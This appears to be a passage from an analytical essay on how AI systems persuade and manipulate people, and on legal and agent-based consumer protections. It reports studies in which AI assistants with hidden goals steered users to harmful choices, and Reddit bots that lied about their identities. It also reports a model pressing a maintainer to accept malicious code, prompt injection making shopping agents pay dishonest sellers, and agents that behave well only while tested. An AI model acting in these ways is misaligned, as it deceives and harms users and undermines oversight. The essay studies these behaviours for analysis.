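The AI might have won because it modeled its listeners better than the debaters did, or simply because it wrote more. On average, a debater took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

In the second experiment, the researchers also tested a version of the AI that wrote replies about as long as a debater's and took as long to send them. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

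The restriction took away most of the AI's words, but the AI could still read what the listener had written and choose a reply. If it had been much better than the debaters at finding the right argument for each person, it should have kept some of its lead in short messages. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

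Participants' ratings are consistent with this. Under the restriction, their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their rating of how understood they felt fell by only about 7.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the restricted AI but were equally persuasive, so they may have chosen or presented their claims better.

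Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that works on a particular listener. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of changing her mind. Twelve claims would then succeed 46% of the time, and 37 would succeed 85% of the time. A persuader with a perfect model of her would need only one. If this last explanation is right, an AI that can write quickly has less need to model its listener well.

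The 2025 experiments include a more direct test of what prediction adds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of two open-source models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

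The selected replies added 1.15 claims per conversation. In the same experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The rest probably came from predicting the listener's reaction. For leading commercial models, however, the gain averaged 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

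Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, as much as the training did. Some instructions based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Personal facts about the listener added far less than the instruction to use evidence.

The amount of information may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this research as evidence that conversations full of information are less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions, so for the donation experiment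 they told the AI to focus on what a gift would achieve.

### More claims, more false ones

A language model told to argue from evidence sounds rational even when some of its evidence is false. Across the 2025 experiments, an automated check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

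The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

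Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including the time she spends writing her own messages. She can't check them all, so she may judge the case by its length. Judging by length is a systematic error that an adversary can exploit without knowing anything about her. Persuasion is also harder to distinguish from manipulation here, because she is free to inspect every reason but has time for very few.

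### Assistants with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested manipulation more directly. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants rated the solutions, talked to an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the solutions again.

Some participants had to buy a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine, and clothes from an online shop. The harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, one that cost more than the budget allowed, and one with a low initial price and an expensive subscription. Other participants dealt with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work. For them, the good option was to tackle the problem, and the harmful options were to avoid it, vent, or blame themselves.

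All the assistants used GPT-4o and had the participant's scores from a personality test. They differed in their instructions:

- The neutral assistant had to give unbiased help.
- The manipulative assistant had a secret target. It would earn 100 points if the participant came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others, and nothing for the good one.
- The third assistant had the same target and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

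The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

| Assistant | Purchases: to harmful | Purchases: to good | Emotional problems: to harmful | Emotional problems: to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on harmful purchases, which still leaves a large gap.)

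The list of tactics made no measurable difference to how often people switched. Most participants also failed to notice anything wrong. In the purchasing tasks, 87% of those with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, as did 79% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. Only 13% and 29%, respectively, mentioned signs of a hidden motive, although the researchers had not asked about one.

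These results are closer to exploitation than a change in political opinion is, because the researchers defined in advance which choices would hurt the participant. But participants could not lose money. The products had no brand names, and participants could not look for more reviews or ask a friend. The neutral assistant also gave good advice, so the gap between the groups includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. Every assistant had information about the participant's personality, so the experiment doesn't show whether this information helped.

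A much larger study supports the finding about tactics. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. They told some versions of the AI to use manipulative techniques, and gave others a hidden goal but told them not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. The AI could change both beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful. The measure of success included honest persuasion, so the study doesn't show how much influence came from manipulation.

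### Why people argue less with a machine

People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

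In pilot studies, people said that an AI would be harder to persuade than a person. Many thought that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Arguing back is part of epistemic vigilance, because it tests a claim before the listener accepts it. If Tomaino is right, telling people they are talking to a machine could make them easier to persuade. However, people may argue harder about their politics or their savings than about when to exercise, which few care deeply about.

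### Few signs of it in the world

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the laboratory results but doubts that they will matter as much as some people fear. Participants in experiments have agreed to talk and are usually paid to, whereas a persuader outside the laboratory first has to get people's attention. Simon thinks this is difficult, and that changing an existing view is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. It puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, AI would save campaigns a useful amount of money but would hardly give them a new kind of power.

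Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

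Foreign propaganda has been no more effective. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli adds that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's evidence is good reason to doubt that chatbots moved millions of votes in 2026, but it doesn't show that people who talk to them can resist. The $187 million mostly tested advertisements, which can't answer objections as a chatbot can. The text messages did start conversations, but with very few people. At the same response rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. If the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten people who replied, the campaign would gain 170 votes, or 0.17% of the voters it contacted. Polls that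 were wrong by four points couldn't detect an effect that small, though it could decide a very close race.

### Influence that would be hard to see

In one real-world experiment, researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts were more successful than 98% of users. When OpenAI had contractors rate the same model's arguments of this kind, they put it ahead of only about 78%. The accounts lied freely, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was manipulation, because readers could not judge who was talking to them. Lying may have made the accounts more persuasive, but the two tests measured different things, so the comparison can't prove it. Users of this forum also ask for arguments, so the accounts didn't have to work to get their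 attention.

Even so, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and rates AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, a forecast that no experiment has tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale. This could be hard to detect, because conversations are private and, as in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most targets may notice nothing. An adversary may also need to persuade only one person. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants, describes an incident during the institute's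 own testing that summer. A model working on a cybersecurity task tried to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The institute also lists reports of extremists who use AI in recruitment and of state-linked groups who use it to get jobs under false identities, but notes that such cases don't show how effective the influence was.

Some adversaries already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people choose to start conversations with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind these chatbots can decide which positions their models argue for. A company that used its chatbot this way would need no canvassers or advertisements, and it could try to persuade the same person many times.

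Repeated conversations might make up for how quickly the effect of a single one fades, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. The nearest evidence is on companionship, from long-term studies reported in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), in which people increasingly wanted an AI's company while enjoying it less. The clearest way to measure the effect if a company favoured one side of an argument would be to give random groups of users differently instructed versions of its chatbot and compare their opinions months later. The company could easily run this experiment, but outsiders would need its cooperation.

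## Laws, product rules and AI assistants as protection, up to 2026

A customer who can't tell on her own when a firm or chatbot is exploiting her may still be safe if she has been taught what to look for, the law forbids the worst terms, or her own AI assistant checks the offer. Her vulnerability isn't structural if one of these defences removes most of the loss at a reasonable cost.

### Teaching people

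Many governments pay for courses on interest, debt and budgeting. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2014) pooled 201 studies of such courses and of financial literacy. The courses explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how people handled their money. Poorer people improved least, as ThinkAdvisor (2013) reported, and within two years even the benefits of extensive teaching were negligible.

A later analysis, *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2020), was more favourable. It used only randomised experiments, 76 of them. According to Collins, in *Education*, it found that courses improved knowledge by 0.2 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.1. Kaiser and colleagues also objected that "variance explained" can make a useful effect look trivial. The results of the two analyses are closer than they sound, because if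 half the people in a study take a course and improve by 0.1 standard deviations, the course explains only 0.25% of the variation.

An effect of 0.1 would hinder an adversary only slightly. If 40% of borrowers would otherwise fall for a certain fee, it would lower that share to about 36%. Kaiser and colleagues thought there were too few long-term studies to say whether the benefit fades.

Psychologists have also tried to "inoculate" people by showing them examples of manipulative techniques. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos as YouTube advertisements, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques within a day. In five experiments with 11,759 people, published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, that those of a game faded sooner, and that reminders helped. But these studies mostly measured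 whether people could spot manipulation, and people who spot it may still give in.

The lessons about money pumps worked much better, but a firm can change the trick once people have learned it.

### Limiting what lenders can charge

The American CARD Act of 2009 restricted the fees that lenders could earn from borrowers' habits, rather than trying to change those habits. It required banks to get a customer's consent before charging her for going over her credit limit, and it limited late fees.

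Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, measured the Act's effect with data on 160 million credit card accounts. The Act covered consumer cards but not small business cards, so they compared how costs changed on the two types. For example, if fees fell by three points on consumer cards and one point on business cards, the law's effect would be the two-point difference, provided that fees on both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

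The limits on credit card fees cut borrowing costs by 1.6% of the average balance per year, or $32 on a balance of $2,000, and saved borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year in total. People with credit scores below 660, which lenders consider risky, saved more than 5.3%, or $106 on the same balance. Fee revenue from those with scores below 620 fell by more than half, according to NBER's *New Evidence on the Effects of Credit Card Regulations* (2014).

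Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that lenders raised interest charges or lent less to make up for the lost fees. In the hotel example, by contrast, a ban on the $40 extras would push the room price up from $80 to $100. The finding suggests that lenders had been keeping much of the fee money as profit instead of using it to lower other prices. The study couldn't determine the longer-run effects, since lenders might later invest less or leave the market.

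The Act also included a nudge, requiring card statements to show how much interest a customer would save by clearing her balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. In Agarwal and colleagues' 2013 version of the study, this raised the share of account holders paying the 36-month amount by half a percentage point, from a base of 5.7%. The later version found no evidence that total payments changed. As a rough comparison, this disclosure did almost nothing, while the Act's limits on what lenders could earn from borrowers' costly habits saved billions.

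### Who the law protects

A fee limit protects every cardholder, but many consumer laws require a judgement about how a typical person would react. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, authorities judge a practice by its effect on an "average consumer", who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If the practice is likely to affect mainly people vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, they judge it by its effect on an average member of that group.

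In the 2024 Compass Banca case, about an Italian lender that offered loans and insurance together, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. It also held that presenting the two products together was not automatically unfair.

Natali Helberger and colleagues think the division is out of date. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), they argue that everyone is vulnerable online, including healthy, well-educated adults, because vulnerability comes from the relationship between a consumer and a firm that observes her, designs the screen she uses and can keep adjusting it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, adds that vulnerability changes with the situation, since exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can alter how anyone responds to pressure. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory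 (2026) proposes that exploiting this "digital vulnerability" should count as a breach of the care a professional trader owes.

The evidence on gym contracts and dark patterns supports Helberger and colleagues' view that ordinary adults lose out to well-designed offers. The evidence that personal data are the main reason is weaker, since firms found most of the weaknesses these offers exploit by testing large groups of people. Calling everyone vulnerable could also hide large differences between people. For example, relative to their balances, borrowers with low credit scores saved over three times as much from the CARD Act as borrowers in general.

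### Proving manipulation

The EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation, which have applied since February 2025. To enforce the broader one, an authority has to establish that:

1. an AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. the aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
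3. they therefore took a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
4. the decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies if a system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, even without a deceptive technique. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They became available in August 2025, when many member states had not yet named the authorities that would impose them.

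An authority could prove the third point most convincingly with a randomised comparison, but usually only the company can run one. The fourth would be hard to prove against a firm that takes two dollars from each of a million people, although the Act also counts significant harm to a group. An authority could more easily build a case against an assistant like the one in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, which had a secret instruction to promote a harmful product, because the instruction is written down.

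The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Cancelling had taken four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, in a process known inside Amazon as "Iliad", after Homer's epic poem.

The law requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms before taking payment details, get informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting payment details before disclosing the terms. The ruling did not require proof that Amazon understood its customers' psychology. Days later, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement included $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, and Amazon agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime.

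The settlement comes to about $71 per affected customer, roughly half the $139 that a year of Prime cost. This doesn't show that Amazon profited, because many of those customers would have joined anyway and members cost money to serve. But a firm that expects a penalty of this size several years later, and only if a regulator catches it, may find it worthwhile to make cancelling difficult.

### The Digital Fairness Act

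On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. It is not yet law, and Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force and are expected to be fully binding by 2030.

The proposal would prohibit any online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". This is easier to prove than a breach of the AI Act because it covers interfaces without AI and doesn't require significant harm. A blacklist would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern in 97% of the most popular websites and apps. The Commission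 could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements across much of the EU.

The definition of vulnerability would also change to include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The new definition would still be narrower than Helberger and colleagues' idea of vulnerability, because a tired shopper on an ordinary evening would probably not qualify.

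A ban on harmful personalised pricing would similarly apply only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. A pricing program could detect that people who shop at 3 a.m. accept higher prices without anyone at the company labelling them vulnerable.

The rule on free trials deals more directly with a predictable error. Customers would get a reminder when the trial ends and would pay only if they then confirmed that they wanted to continue. Someone who forgot would lose the service but wouldn't be charged. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, approves of the rule in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), but points out that it doesn't cover trials that cost a token amount, so a firm could avoid it by charging one euro.

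The Commission could add new dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law, which would help it keep up with firms that change their tactics. Another provision would ban conduct designed to get around the new digital rules.

Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch for autoplay, endless scrolling and other features that encourage compulsive use. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that relying on an off switch leaves users to protect themselves, as cookie banners did. Research on defaults suggests that few people will use it.

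The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including wasted time. That is about €30 per person in the EU. This estimate is a forecast, unlike the CARD Act figure.

### A machine that does the checking

A person could also gain modelling power by letting an AI agent shop, negotiate or check bills for her. The phone company could take up to $2 a bill because checking cost the customer that much. If an agent can check the bill for two cents, that limit falls to two cents.

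Agents could also make some existing laws work better. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a 2026 paper by Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that disclosure rules were built around limits on human attention that agents don't share. An agent can read the forty pages of terms that its user skips. Busch cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030.

But AI agents also make predictable errors. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop on a mock retail site, shuffling the products' positions and varying their prices, ratings and labels. The models generally preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but their choices also depended on position, which wouldn't affect a faultless shopper. Different models favoured different parts of the page. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored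 and to choose those the site endorsed. When another AI reworded a product's description to appeal to these shoppers, the product's sales sometimes rose substantially.

Order mattered even more in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers' simulation of a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality. Unlike Simon's house seller, these agents could have waited and compared offers at almost no cost.

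Some of the agents were also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a business hides instructions in its messages. Several models sent all their payments to the dishonest sellers, while others mostly resisted. Newer models may have lost some of these weaknesses, but an adversary can search for the remaining ones more effectively than it could search for weaknesses in people. Dezfouli and colleagues' program was trained against an imperfect imitation of human players, whereas a seller can test tricks on the same agent its customers use, as many times as it likes, without the customers noticing. A successful trick may then work against everyone who uses that agent.

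An AI agent can easily correct some of these errors. It can shuffle a list of products before reading it, whereas a person can't forget the order in which she saw them. It can also wait for several offers or ask a different model to check its choice.

The quality of the agent also matters in negotiations. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI buyers and sellers bargain over consumer goods. Some models got much better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. If richer customers can afford better agents, they could also gain an advantage in modelling the other side.

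### Whose agent it is

An agent that serves its user well needs to know her budget, her tastes and what she would settle for. That knowledge makes it the party best placed to exploit her. A house buyer who tells his agent that he would pay up to $25,000 is safe only until the seller learns this limit.

The CERRE paper warns that a merchant that runs an agent has a reason to steer customers towards its own products, and that customers may be unable to see this happening. The owner of an independent agent can have a similar incentive, because the shopkeeper who earned $10 more on the worse kettle could afford to pay the owner almost $10 for each customer the agent sent to that kettle.

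The Digital Fairness Act would be the first EU law with specific rules for such agents. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, explains that a user would have to choose one of three settings when she first used an agent:

- She confirms every contract.
- She confirms only certain kinds, for example those above a price she sets.
- The agent makes contracts without asking her.

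She could change the setting at any time. The proposal also includes a duty to inform users, meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents". But knowing about a conflict of interest helps a user only if she acts on it, and many people will use an agent because they don't want to read notices. Confirming each purchase gives her little protection if the agent has already left the better kettle off the list.

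Other questions remain open. CERRE's paper, published before the proposal, observed that EU law protected people, but not their agents, from dark patterns. It also found existing rules unclear about who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. In Britain, four regulators set out in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) how existing law applies to personal agents.

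A regulator or consumer group could test an agent's loyalty by giving it thousands of shopping tasks with known best answers and checking whether its mistakes favour whoever pays its owner. This would be much easier with agents than with human advisers, since testers can give an agent the same choice twice and change only the commission. The testers would need to look like ordinary customers, because an agent that detected the test could behave well until it ended.
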